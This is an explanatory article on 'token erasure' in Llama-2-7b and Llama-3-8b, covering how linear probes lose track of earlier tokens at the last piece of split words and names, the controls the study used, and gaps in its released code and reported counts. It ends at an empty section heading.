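# Token erasure as a signature of implicit vocabulary items in language models

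## Tokens, words and the idea of an implicit vocabulary

Token erasure is an effect inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots. When a word or name reaches the model in several pieces, simple probes applied at the last piece quickly become unable to identify the pieces the model has just processed. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) described the effect in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* and used it to list the words and phrases that a model seems to handle as units. Such a list is useful because models take in text as pieces that do not always match whole words or phrases.

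A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rarer one into several pieces. Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, has a list of about 32,000 tokens, and its tokenizer splits "northeastern" into _n, ort, he and astern (the underscore stands for the space before the word). None of these pieces means "north" or "east", and he and astern are words with unrelated meanings. The same tokenizer splits "patrolling" into pat and rolling. The model still handles both words, but it is not obvious how.

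### How a tokenizer cuts words

The token boundaries come from byte-pair encoding, an old compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems then typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle anything outside it. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol. It repeats this step for as many merges as the designer has chosen, which leaves frequent words whole and rare words in pieces.

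Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges produce, among other things, the symbols "low" and a word-final "er". The unseen word "lower" is then split into "low" and "er", where a grammarian would split it. This match is lucky, because the procedure uses only counts, and Sennrich and colleagues concede in a footnote that some of its splits are opaque. Their own list contained the symbol "safeguar", although later merges had turned every occurrence of it in the training text into part of "safeguard". The token "astern" in Llama's vocabulary probably has a similar history, as an intermediate step in building "eastern".

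Small changes in spelling affect how a word is split into tokens. "Hawaii" is two tokens (_Hawai and i), while "hawaii" is four (_ha, w, ai and i). A missing space can have the same effect. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, gives the example of "Harvard", which is a single token after a space but is otherwise split into "Har" and "vard". The model can therefore receive one word as several different token sequences, and it has to map each of them to the same meaning.

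Models do not always recover a word from its pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, forced Llama-2-7b to read "advanced", normally one token, as two. When the word was split into `_ad` and `vanced`, the model predicted nearly the same continuations as for the intact token, such as "technology". When it was split into `_advance` and `d`, a much better division linguistically, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the `d` were the start of "draft" or "diet". This is probably because `vanced` occurs in hardly any other word, whereas a lone `d` could belong to thousands. This is only one example, but it suggests that a piece helps by identifying the word, whether or not the piece itself has a meaning.

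Failures like this are hard to see in ordinary use. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier work in which odd tokenization had little visible effect on performance except in tests that targeted the weakness. The problem persists in newer systems. Busigin and Pinter still describe subword tokenization as near-universal.

### Hidden states and the order of reading

Llama-2-7b is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Thirty-two layers then revise that vector one after another. The vector at a token position after a given layer is called the hidden state. The model predicts the next token by using the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every entry in its token list.

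Each layer has two parts. The attention block collects information from the states at other positions. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, transforms the state at each position separately and has no access to the rest of the text. Both work by addition. If h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, then

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the feed-forward block. Feucht and colleagues give the embedding the number −1 and the output of the first layer the number 0, so Llama-2-7b's layers run from 0 to 31. Since the blocks only add, the original embedding stays in the sum through all the layers unless some later contribution cancels it or swamps it. One would therefore expect a state to go on showing which token it started from.

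In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The state at "Space" is therefore the same whether the next word is "Needle", "Jam" or "Station". The model cannot add anything about Seattle at that position, because the text may be about the film *Space Jam*. Tokenization can delay identification a little further. A diagram in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) shows the landmark's name as four tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", so the full name is available only at "le".

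Feucht and colleagues add that a model doesn't always need the last token to identify a name. After "The", "E" and "iff", it may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower, and the remaining tokens, "el" and "Tower", add little. How early this happens depends on how common the name is and how informative the surrounding text is. For most names, the last token is still the earliest point at which a model can reliably determine the meaning.

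### Lexical items and the case for a stored list

In linguistics, a lexical item is a word or phrase that functions as a single unit of meaning. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues give the examples of the word "antihero", the names "Neil Young" and "Lake Louise", and the idiom "break a leg". Many such items are non-compositional, in that their meaning does not follow from the meanings of their parts. For example, someone who knows only the words "break" and "leg" could not work out that "break a leg" is a way to wish an actor luck. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* makes the same point with "social security".

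Feucht and colleagues stretch the notion of non-compositionality when they apply it to tokens. To an English speaker, "northeastern" is compositional, built from "north", "east" and a suffix. It becomes non-compositional only when the tokenizer splits it into _n, ort, he and astern. "Patrolling" also has a transparent structure until the tokenizer splits it in the wrong place. Which words count as non-compositional therefore depends partly on the tokenizer. This is one reason the 2024 study compared Llama-2-7b with Llama-3-8b, whose token list has about 128,000 entries.

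The argument for a stored vocabulary rests on this arbitrariness. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness" split into un, h and appiness. If the pieces were un, happi and ness, a model could in principle work out the meaning from rules that also apply to other words, since un- negates and -ness turns an adjective into a noun. No such rule leads from h and appiness to the meaning of "happiness", so the model must have learned that these pieces in this order have that meaning, and must store that link somewhere in its weights. Feucht and colleagues take from the linguist M. Lynne Murphy the general principle that an arbitrary link between form and meaning has to be stored.

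A model's implicit vocabulary is the set of lexical items that it treats as units although its tokenizer has no single token for them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses the similar term "pseudo-vocabulary", and Kaplan and colleagues write of an "inner lexicon", which they compare with the mental lexicon that psychologists attribute to people. The related process, in which the model combines the tokens of a word or phrase into one representation, is called detokenization.

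The argument establishes that the information must be in the weights, but not how it is stored. A literal list with one slot per item is unlikely on grounds of size alone. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than a billion ordered pairs, and even more longer sequences, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that no model could give each possible sequence its own neuron. Most of those pairs are junk that no model needs to remember, but even the useful ones may share neurons. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly describe their lexicon as "soft", because a word's representation can draw on several stored vectors, in more than one layer. The argument also doesn't cover phrases that are common yet transparent. "Gold medalists" needs no storage, since its parts explain it, but a model might store it anyway because it appears so often, and only measurement can show whether it does.

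### Facts at the last token of a name

Two studies of factual recall told Feucht and colleagues where to measure. Neither was about vocabulary.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model can barely identify the landmark. In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores a single hidden state to its clean value. If the probability of the right answer recovers, that state carried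 the information needed for the prediction.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 (counting the embedding layer as 0), recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half the loss. The feed-forward contributions at that position had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

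In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what information builds up at the last token of a subject's name. They ranked every token in the model's vocabulary by treating the hidden state there as the model's final output, then counted how many of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50%, well above the share at the subject's first token or at the position just after the name. The average of the subject's raw embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2, so the model's layers must have added most of this information.

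To find out which blocks added it, Geva and colleagues set the updates at that position to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early feed-forward updates cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%. They call the process subject enrichment. They caution that reading a hidden state as if it were an output is only approximate, and less accurate in early layers.

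Later work mostly agrees that the subject's last token is important, but complicates the account of which components matter there. In GPT-J, a somewhat larger model, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a strong effect of attention at that token in the very first layers. It tentatively attributed this to the model recognising the name and chunking its tokens together, which is close to detokenization. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early feed-forward pattern. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more than the feed-forward blocks. One of their three tests did not show this, so the relative contributions of attention and feed-forward blocks in those models are less certain than the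 importance of the subject's last token.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) copied hidden states from one prompt into another that asked the same question about a different subject. In early and middle layers, copying the state at the subject's token transferred the subject's identity in 90 to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the end of the prompt did so in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed, because the information moves from the subject's token to the end of the prompt.

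These findings don't show whether the last position also keeps the name itself, since a state could hold a great deal about a film but nothing about how its title is written. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tried to get models to write out a whole name from its last hidden state alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The one model tested on random three-token sequences reproduced 9% of them. Models clearly handle names differently from random sequences, but for more than a third of names, that single state was not enough to recover the exact wording.

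Feucht and colleagues had taken a simpler approach a year earlier. They reasoned that if the last position stands for the whole name, the state there might directly encode the tokens that came before it, and they expected to find them. In their example, *Star Wars* is two tokens, so whatever the model assembles about the films should gather at "Wars", and the question is whether the state there still contains "Star".

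## Measuring what a hidden state says about nearby tokens

Feucht and colleagues tested their expectation with linear probes. A linear probe is a single matrix that maps a hidden state to a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the token that was actually at a given position reliably gets the top score, the hidden state contains that token in a form that a matrix can extract. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, since the state may still contain the token in another form.

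### From a hidden state to a guess

In Llama-2-7b, a hidden state h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. The probe has a row of 4,096 weights, w(v), for each entry v. Multiplying each weight by the matching number in the hidden state and adding up the products gives that entry's score:

s(v) = w(v) · h

The softmax function then turns the 32,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

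P(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), with the sum running over all entries u.

The probe predicts the token with the highest probability, and top-1 accuracy is the percentage of positions at which this prediction is correct. Random guessing would be correct about once in 32,000 tries, although always predicting a very common token, such as a comma, would do much better. Accuracy falls by the same amount whether the correct token drops from first place to second or to last.

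Many linear classifiers also add a constant, called a bias, to each score so that they can favour common answers whatever the input. The classifiers in the code that Feucht and colleagues released have no bias, so every score depends on the hidden state.

The offset determines which token a probe predicts. Feucht and colleagues used offsets from −3 to +1. At the last token of "northeastern" (_n, ort, he, astern), the probe for offset 0 should predict astern, the one for −1 he, the one for −2 ort, and the one for −3 _n. The probe for +1 predicts the token after the word. The correct tokens can be read from the text, so the data needs no manual labeling.

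Each combination of layer and offset has its own probe, because a model may encode a token differently at different depths. The probes cover the embedding, layers 0 to 31, and a "layer 32", which is the output of layer 31 after a final rescaling step, just before the model computes its next-token probabilities. With five offsets, these 34 layer positions give 170 probes for each model.

A probe can predict a token correctly even when the hidden state does not contain that token. At the embedding layer, the state at "York" is the same in every text because attention has not yet added information from other positions. A probe for offset −1 can still often predict "New" correctly, because "New" often comes before "York". The scripts that Feucht (2024) released include a function that tabulates such pairs, with "New York" as the example. Accuracy at the embedding layer therefore indicates how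 accurate a probe can be using word statistics alone.

### Training and size

Feucht and colleagues trained the probe on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept the language model's weights fixed and adjusted the probe's matrix to reduce −log P(v) at each position, which raises the probability of the correct token v. Training used AdamW, a standard method for adjusting weights in small steps, with a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 4 and 16 epochs (passes through the data). They chose these settings by random search, judging them by performance on a separate sample of 279,000 tokens.

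The batch size of 4 counts documents, each a few hundred tokens long. By default, Feucht's scripts also add up the gradients from 30 batches before each weight update. If the published probes used that default, each update drew on 120 documents, and each probe received only about 130 updates in total. Other defaults in the scripts (one document per batch and eight epochs) differ from the values in the paper, so downloading the published probes is a more reliable way to get the originals than running the training script unchanged.

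Each probe for Llama-2-7b has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million. Llama-3-8b has hidden states of the same size but 128,256 vocabulary entries, so each of its probes has about 525 million. Together, the 170 probes for Llama-2-7b have about 22 billion weights, roughly three times as many as the model itself. Each probe took 6 to 8 hours to train on an RTX A6000 graphics card. At that rate, training a full set for one model would take a single card six to eight weeks.

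The probe has about 306 weights for every training token, so it could easily memorise its training text, and only accuracy on unseen text is informative. The number of examples per vocabulary entry matters even more. On average, each entry in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary is the right answer about 13 times in the sample. For Llama-3-8b, a sample of that size would give an average of about three. Commas and words like "the" account for thousands of examples, while many entries occur once or never. If an entry is never the right answer, training only lowers its score, and the probe will almost never choose it, however clearly the hidden state encodes it.

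Entries that never occur lower the accuracy curve at every layer, so they can't produce a sudden fall. Entries with only a few examples are a bigger problem because they could make accuracy fall with depth, and the fall would be steeper for rare tokens. At the embedding layer, every occurrence of a token has the same vector, so one or two examples may be enough for the offset-0 probe to learn it. In deeper layers the vector varies with the context, and a probe trained on three occurrences may fail on the fourth. Since the fragments of split words and unusual names are often rare, this effect could in principle look like erasure.

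Feucht and colleagues gave two reasons for rejecting a version of this objection, that the probes had seen too few tokens from names. First, a lack of training examples should also hurt the probes at the first and middle tokens of names, where the drop is much milder. Second, they counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text, and the median was zero both for sequences from names and for other sequences. The effect remained when they removed the few non-name sequences that did occur often.

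The second argument is weaker than it looks. The counting function in Feucht's scripts records only the token to predict and the token at the position being read, ignoring any tokens between them. At offset −2, it therefore counts "the big tower" and "the small tower" as the same sequence. Low counts for both groups make it unlikely that the probes did better on ordinary text by memorising its sequences, but they don't show that the individual tokens appeared equally often as correct answers. The comparison with first and middle tokens is better evidence, and training the probes on several million tokens would be a more direct test.

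### The slope on ordinary text

Feucht and colleagues ran the Llama-2-7b probes on 273,000 Pile tokens from outside the training sample. On average, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually over the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose. These averages are the baseline for comparison with names.

This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained to predict the next token. By the last layer, the state has to encode that prediction, and the exact spelling of what came before matters less. Each layer also adds information to the original embedding, and a probe has to separate the two.

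A fall in accuracy therefore counts as erasure only if it is clearly faster than the fall at other tokens over the same layers. If accuracy for the previous token fell by 40 points over the early layers at the ends of names and by 35 points everywhere else, the fall at names would be little evidence of anything special about words.

The Pile curve is an imperfect baseline. It averages over all tokens, including the last tokens of names and split words, so it already includes some of any effect at those tokens. The probes also trained on Pile text, whereas the main tests use Wikipedia articles and short factual prompts. Short prompts pose another problem because every text begins with the same start marker, which the scripts exclude at offset 0 but keep as a possible answer at negative offsets, where it is easy to recover. The other tokens in the same test texts are therefore a fairer comparison,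 and Feucht and colleagues report results for them alongside their main results.

### Earlier measurements

Researchers had reported the gradual slope before 2024. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained small transformers on the same text for different tasks. One model learned to translate, one to predict the next token, and one to recover masked or replaced tokens. Each had six layers and hidden states of 512 numbers.

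Their first test used mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted the hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters. The mutual information between token T and cluster C is

I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the token and H(T | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known. In the next-token model, the states revealed less and less about the current token from layer to layer, and more and more about the next one.

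Mutual information is difficult to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge, so they also ran a simpler test. They took 1,000 occurrences each of 100 fairly common words and mixed them with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They then checked what share of a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. This share declined in much the same way. In a similar test for adjacent words, the previous token became less important with depth and the next token became more important.

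Their explanation is that training pushes a network to keep information that helps with its task and discard the rest. This fits an earlier result by Zhang and Bowman, in which untrained networks of an older type beat trained ones at a test of word identity. The untrained networks would have kept more information about the words because training had not pushed them to discard it.

These tests covered only common words and averaged over all occurrences of each word, so they could not have revealed a special effect at the last piece of a rare word. Voita and colleagues also found that the states of frequent tokens change more between layers than those of rare tokens, although in the next-token model this difference faded towards the top layers. If large models behave similarly, the rarity of word fragments should, if anything, make their states change less. This is only weak evidence against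 rarity as the cause of erasure, because a state can change a lot without losing its token, and because the result doesn't address scarce training data, which is a problem with the probe and not the model.

A second 2019 study, *On Identifiability in Transformers*, seems at first to contradict the slope. Brunner, Liu and colleagues studied BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions and learns to fill in masked tokens. They trained a linear map, also without a bias, to turn a hidden state back into the embedding it started from, then picked the closest match among the input embeddings of the same text. This identified 93% of tokens correctly even at the last layer.

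Part of the difference arises because the test was easier. Their texts averaged 58 tokens, so the map selected from an average of 58 candidates instead of 32,000. BERT's input embeddings also include position information, which could help identify the right one. The rest of the difference probably comes from BERT's task. Training a model to restore masked tokens encourages it to represent, at each position, the token that belongs there. In the similar model that Voita and colleagues trained, information about the token fell in the lower layers and recovered in the top two.

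Two other results from Brunner and colleagues help interpret the Llama probes. They estimated how much each input token contributed to a hidden state by measuring how sensitive the state was to small changes in that token's embedding. The median contribution of the token at the state's own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the last. A token can therefore remain easy to identify when it contributes only about a tenth of the total, so a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much of a state is about a token. Brunner and colleagues also tested maps on layers other than the ones they were trained on. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of tokens at the last two layers, while a map trained on the last layer did at least as well on nearly all the earlier ones. Reusing an early-layer probe deeper in a model can make tokens look lost when only their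 encoding has changed, which is a good reason to train a new probe for every layer.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict tokens two or more places ahead from a single hidden state of GPT-J. The 2024 probes mostly predict tokens the model has already read. Wallace and Bau co-authored both papers.

Like the work of Feucht and colleagues, *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) tests what a word's representation encodes about nearby words. It uses probes for each word of short sentences with a fixed form, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". One probe might try to recover information about "lawyer" from the representation of "questioned". Because the form is fixed, the results can show whether, for example, verbs carry more information about their subjects than nouns do. This design requires every unit to have a grammatical role. The fragment "he" in "northeastern"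 has none, so Feucht and colleagues had to identify neighbours by their distance in tokens.

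## What happens at the last token of a word or name

At the last token of a name, the accuracy of linear probes falls sharply over the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. Other tokens in the same texts show no such fall. Feucht and colleagues had expected the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" to contain "Star". The pattern also appears at the ends of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, and it holds in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. The term "erasure" refers only to what a linear probe can recover.

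### Names in factual prompts

The main experiment uses CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts that Meng and colleagues compiled to study factual recall. Each prompt names a subject and stops just before the answer. For example, the correct completion of "Mount Passel is in" is "Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept only the prompts that a model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. The model probably recognises the subjects in these prompts, although it could have guessed some answers. They then compared probe accuracy at the last token of each subject with accuracy at all other tokens in the prompts, including words like "is" and "in" and the earlier tokens of longer subjects.

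At the last token of a subject, accuracy at offset 0 (the current token) drops steeply within the early layers, while on ordinary text it declines gradually. Offset 0 should be the easiest to predict, since the state starts out as the token's own embedding. The steep drop may be the more surprising half of the result, because the layers only add to that embedding.

At offset −1, probe accuracy must rise before it can fall, because at the embedding layer a probe at "Wars" can only guess "Star" from word statistics. Attention then brings in information about the actual previous token. On ordinary text, this information slowly becomes harder to recover, but at the end of a subject most of the loss happens in early layers.

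Results for offsets −2 and −3 are harder to interpret because the length of the name determines whether those tokens belong to it. In "the movie Star Wars", the tokens two and three places before "Wars" are "movie" and "the", which are outside the name, whereas in a four-token name both would be inside it. An average over all subjects mixes the two cases, so a drop in probe accuracy at these offsets could come from tokens in the name or from the words before it. The erasure claim does not cover offset +1, the next token.

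Feucht and colleagues write on their project page that the token information becomes less recoverable "around layer 10". To measure the drop, they later inspected the curves and chose to compare layers 1 and 9. Layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 9 is the tenth of the model's 32 layers, less than a third of the way through.

The size of the drop is less clear than its location. Feucht and colleagues plotted the accuracies as curves but did not give the values in a table or state the size of the drop in the text, so the claim that it is much steeper at the ends of names rests on a visual comparison of plots. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could calculate the difference, because the probes and test data are public.

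It is also unclear from the paper and its code which prompts the curves cover. Feucht and colleagues added prompts from Wikidata about the creators of albums, films and series, which raised the number of prompts with correct answers to 12,135 for Llama-2-7b and 13,995 for the newer model. The captions of the main figures give smaller numbers, 5,063 and 5,495, but in the notes to their code, Feucht and colleagues say they used the enlarged file for all the CounterFact tests. If they did, about 58% of the Llama-2-7b prompts would be about titles such as *Star Wars*, which often consist of ordinary words. Otherwise, the subjects would be the broader mix of people, places and other things in the original collection.

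Feucht's released testing script has a related fault. It is meant to remove prompts that the model answered incorrectly, but it does so only if the data file is called "counterfact_expandeds.csv", with a stray "s". The script accepts only the correct spelling, so it never removes them. This probably didn't affect the published curves, since their captions give the filtered numbers, but anyone who reruns the script as released will also test prompts that the model got wrong.

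### Split words and names in running text

CounterFact prompts are short and repetitive, so the effect could have been an artifact of their format. To test this, Feucht and colleagues ran the same probes on two kinds of items in 500 English Wikipedia articles, about 256,000 tokens.

The researchers first looked at words that the tokenizer splits, such as "intermittent" (inter, mitt, ent), treating anything between two spaces as a word. At the last tokens of these words, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell much as it did at the ends of CounterFact subjects. Models can look up facts about a film title or a mountain, but "intermittent" has a meaning and few facts attached to it, and its last token still shows the pattern. This matters for the idea of an implicit vocabulary because it suggests that looking up facts isn't what causes the drop.

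Feucht and colleagues then used spaCy, a standard language-processing program, to find named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in the same articles. They left out dates, times, percentages, sums of money, quantities and other numbers. Llama-2-7b has a separate token for each digit, and they thought it might process strings of digits differently from names. The remaining entities showed the same effect.

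| Last tokens tested | Text | Cases for Llama-2-7b | Cases for Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact subjects | Short factual prompts | 5,063 | 5,495 |
| Split words | 500 Wikipedia articles | 80,606 | 91,935 |
| Named entities | The same articles | 36,723 | 36,723 |

The Wikipedia counts in the figure captions seem too high for English text, where the most common words are single tokens. A split word has at least two tokens, so 80,606 split words would take up at least 161,000 of the 256,000 tokens, or 63%. The count may include every token inside a split word, but that would not explain why it is higher for Llama-3-8b, whose larger vocabulary should split fewer words.

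The entity counts are also suspicious because they are identical, and two different tokenizers should not produce exactly the same number of multi-token names. The match would make sense if 36,723 were the number of all names spaCy found, including one-token names. Feucht's script does mark one-token names, but it also records the length of each name so that a later step could remove them. These questions make the sample sizes uncertain, but they give no reason to doubt the general shape of the curves, since even a tenth of the stated cases would be a large sample.

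The script probably understates the effect because it treats adjacent multi-token words as one span. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Barack Obama" into Bar, ack, Ob and ama, so the word test counts only "ama" as a last token. If "ack" then falls into the comparison group, although it also ends a word, the two groups become more alike. This can hide part of a difference between them but is unlikely to create one.

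Llama-3-8b gave similar results in all three tests. Its vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2-7b's, so it splits different words in different places. The effect is therefore not specific to one list of tokens. These results are weaker evidence about language models in general, because both models come from the same company and have similar designs.

### What the controls rule out

If the drop occurred because name fragments are rare, it should appear at "Star" as well as at "Wars". Feucht and colleagues plotted the first, middle and last tokens of CounterFact subjects separately.

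Feucht and colleagues report the effect "only for last subject tokens" in the figure's caption, but in the appendix they write that the drop also exists at first and middle tokens, where it "is not as drastic". The two statements are compatible if the milder drop is just the gradual decline seen on ordinary text. Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether the drop is somewhat steeper than that.

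Some extra drop at middle tokens would not be surprising, because some of them end shorter units. At "York" in "New York Times", the model has no access to the next token. If it treats "New York" as a unit, "York" should show erasure, although this test counts it as a middle token. The same applies to "ack" in "Barack Obama". Since middle tokens include both true fragments and the ends of shorter units, their average should show a weaker version of the effect. This is consistent with the interpretation that the model forms units, but it makes the exact boundaries of a name harder to find from the drop alone.

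The three positions also differ in what the probes must predict. At offset 0, the comparison is fair because the answer is always part of a name. At offset −1, the answer for a first token is whatever precedes the name, often a common word such as "of". So only middle tokens, which exist in names of three or more tokens, provide a close comparison for the last token's loss of the previous token.

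Another control separates subjects by length. When a subject is a single token, the −1 probe identifies the previous token almost 100% of the time, which is better than at tokens outside subjects. With subjects of two or three tokens, the pattern resembles the main result. Being the subject of a factual prompt is therefore not enough to cause erasure, since a model has to retrieve facts about one-token subjects too. Erasure seems to occur in longer subjects because the previous token is part of the name.

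This is probably the most informative control in the study, but some of the contrast could arise because the words before one-token subjects are easier to predict. CounterFact prompts follow templates, so those words come from a small set of common words. A probe has seen "of" thousands of times in training and may have seen "Star" only a few times. A stricter test would track the same preceding word in both cases. For example, "of" is one place back from "Iran" in "of Iran" and two places back from "Wars" in "of Star Wars". If "of" remained recoverable at "Wars" while "Star" did not, the drop would clearly be limited to tokens within the name.

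In 55% of the tested prompts, the subject comes first, so the token before it is the start marker, which is easy to identify. Feucht and colleagues removed these cases from the plot for first tokens. They also report that accuracy for one-token subjects is still nearly 100% without these cases, so the marker alone doesn't explain the high accuracy in that control.

They don't mention removing it from the main comparison. Every prompt has exactly one position where the marker is the right answer at offset −1, which is about one answer in ten for a ten-token prompt. When a longer subject opens the prompt, that position is the subject's first token, which belongs to the comparison group. These easy answers raise the comparison group's accuracy and make the gap at the ends of names look larger. Erasure also appears in the Wikipedia tests, which largely avoid this problem because an article averages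 about 500 tokens.

The last control, the count of test sequences in the probes' training text, only makes it unlikely that the probes did better on ordinary tokens by memorising sequences. Most of these controls have gaps individually, but the gaps differ, so a rival explanation would have to account for all the results together. If rare fragments caused the effect, it should also appear at middle tokens. Prompt format should not matter in Wikipedia articles, and an explanation based on factual recall would have to cover the word "intermittent". Something specific quite likely happens when a sequence of tokens completes a word or name, but the size of the effect and how sharply it stops at the boundary are much less certain.

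### Comparisons that are missing

The CounterFact tests cover only names that the model probably knows. Feucht and colleagues note that they did not test in-between cases, such as plausible names of fictional towns or the names of people who aren't famous. If the drop disappeared for invented names, this would support the idea that it depends on a stored item. If it remained, the model might be treating anything that looks like a name as a unit, even if it hasn't stored that name.

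A partial test would take little work, because Feucht's script takes a data file with a column that records whether each model answered each prompt correctly. One could compare the curves for right and wrong answers, although a model can have learned a lot about a mountain and still give the wrong continent for it. Invented names would make a clearer test, particularly if they used the same fragments as real ones.

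A second gap is that nobody matched the many ordinary phrases in the comparison group to the names for frequency. If the probe at "of" in "a number of" also quickly lost the ability to identify "number", erasure would look like a response to any familiar sequence, whether or not it is a unit of meaning. A useful experiment would compare names with phrases whose meaning follows from their words, choosing phrases that are equally common and contain equally rare tokens.

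Busigin and Pinter included a control of roughly this kind in their work on how models assemble split words. They took the output of the attention block in layer 1 of Llama-2-7b from one run and inserted it into a run with a different word ending in the same token. This moved the second run 50.8% of the way towards the first for split words, but only 6.2% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", by a measure suited to both. The model therefore handles the end of a split word differently from that of an ordinary two-word sequence. The experiment did not test whether the earlier token becomes harder to read, and "the cat" is not a set phrase, so the question about familiar phrases remains open.

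Busigin and Pinter force the model to read single-token words in two pieces, which suggests another test for erasure. One could run the probes on the same word in the same sentence, once whole and once split, so that only the tokens change. The test is whether the current token becomes harder to identify only when the word is split. One could also compare splits from which the model recovers the word with splits from which it doesn't. If erasure is a sign of successful assembly, it should be stronger when the model recovers the word.

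All the tests use English, which Feucht and colleagues attribute to being native speakers. This leaves out the languages where the question may matter most, since tokenizers built mainly on English text tend to cut other languages into more pieces. Splitting at spaces would also fail to find words in Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

The evidence also comes from only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither larger Llama models nor any other family. Feucht's training script has an option for Pythia-6.9b, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, but the testing script accepts only the two Llama models, and the paper has no Pythia results. Other families could well differ. Choe and colleagues found that early attention plays a larger part in factual recall in Qwen models than in Llama models, so the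 timing of erasure may not be the same there.

### Evidence since 2024

No replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though the search used only a few arXiv queries and could have missed one. The evidence for the effect therefore still comes from the original study. Later papers mostly cite that study as background and examine how models build words.

In the most closely related study, Busigin and Pinter found that all twelve models they tested, from eight families, combine the pieces of a split word at its last token early in the network. This makes it more plausible that erasure occurs outside the Llama family. But they measured how well the model reconstructs the whole word, and a model could do this while keeping the pieces easy to decode.

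Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, also used probes at the relevant position, but to study spelling. They tested 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They placed common English words of three to nine letters in a neutral sentence that states only that the word appears there, and trained probes to recover properties such as the word's first or last letter from the hidden states at its own tokens. Their baseline was the best guess from simple features such as the word's length and the set of letters it contains.

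At the word's last token, the probes identified the last letter 31 percentage points more often than the baseline did, averaged over the models. The advantage was 18 points when the probes used the average of the states at all the word's tokens. The end of the word is therefore readable at its last token, but this doesn't necessarily contradict erasure, because 73% of the 31-point advantage was already present in the embedding, before the model had done any processing. Acharya and colleagues also chose the most suitable of 12 layers spread through each model, which could be a layer before the drop.

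For the first letter, by contrast, only 53 to 56% of the advantage was present in the embeddings, and intermediate layers added the rest. Spelling can therefore become easier to read in the same part of the network where, in the Llama models, token identity becomes harder to read at the ends of split words. The comparison is loose, because identifying one of 26 letters is far easier for a probe than identifying one of 32,000 tokens. The main results also combine single-token and multi-token words, and common short words are often single tokens. Separate layer-by-layer curves for split and unsplit words would bring the data from these 16 models much closer to a test of erasure.

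## How the last position comes to represent the whole word

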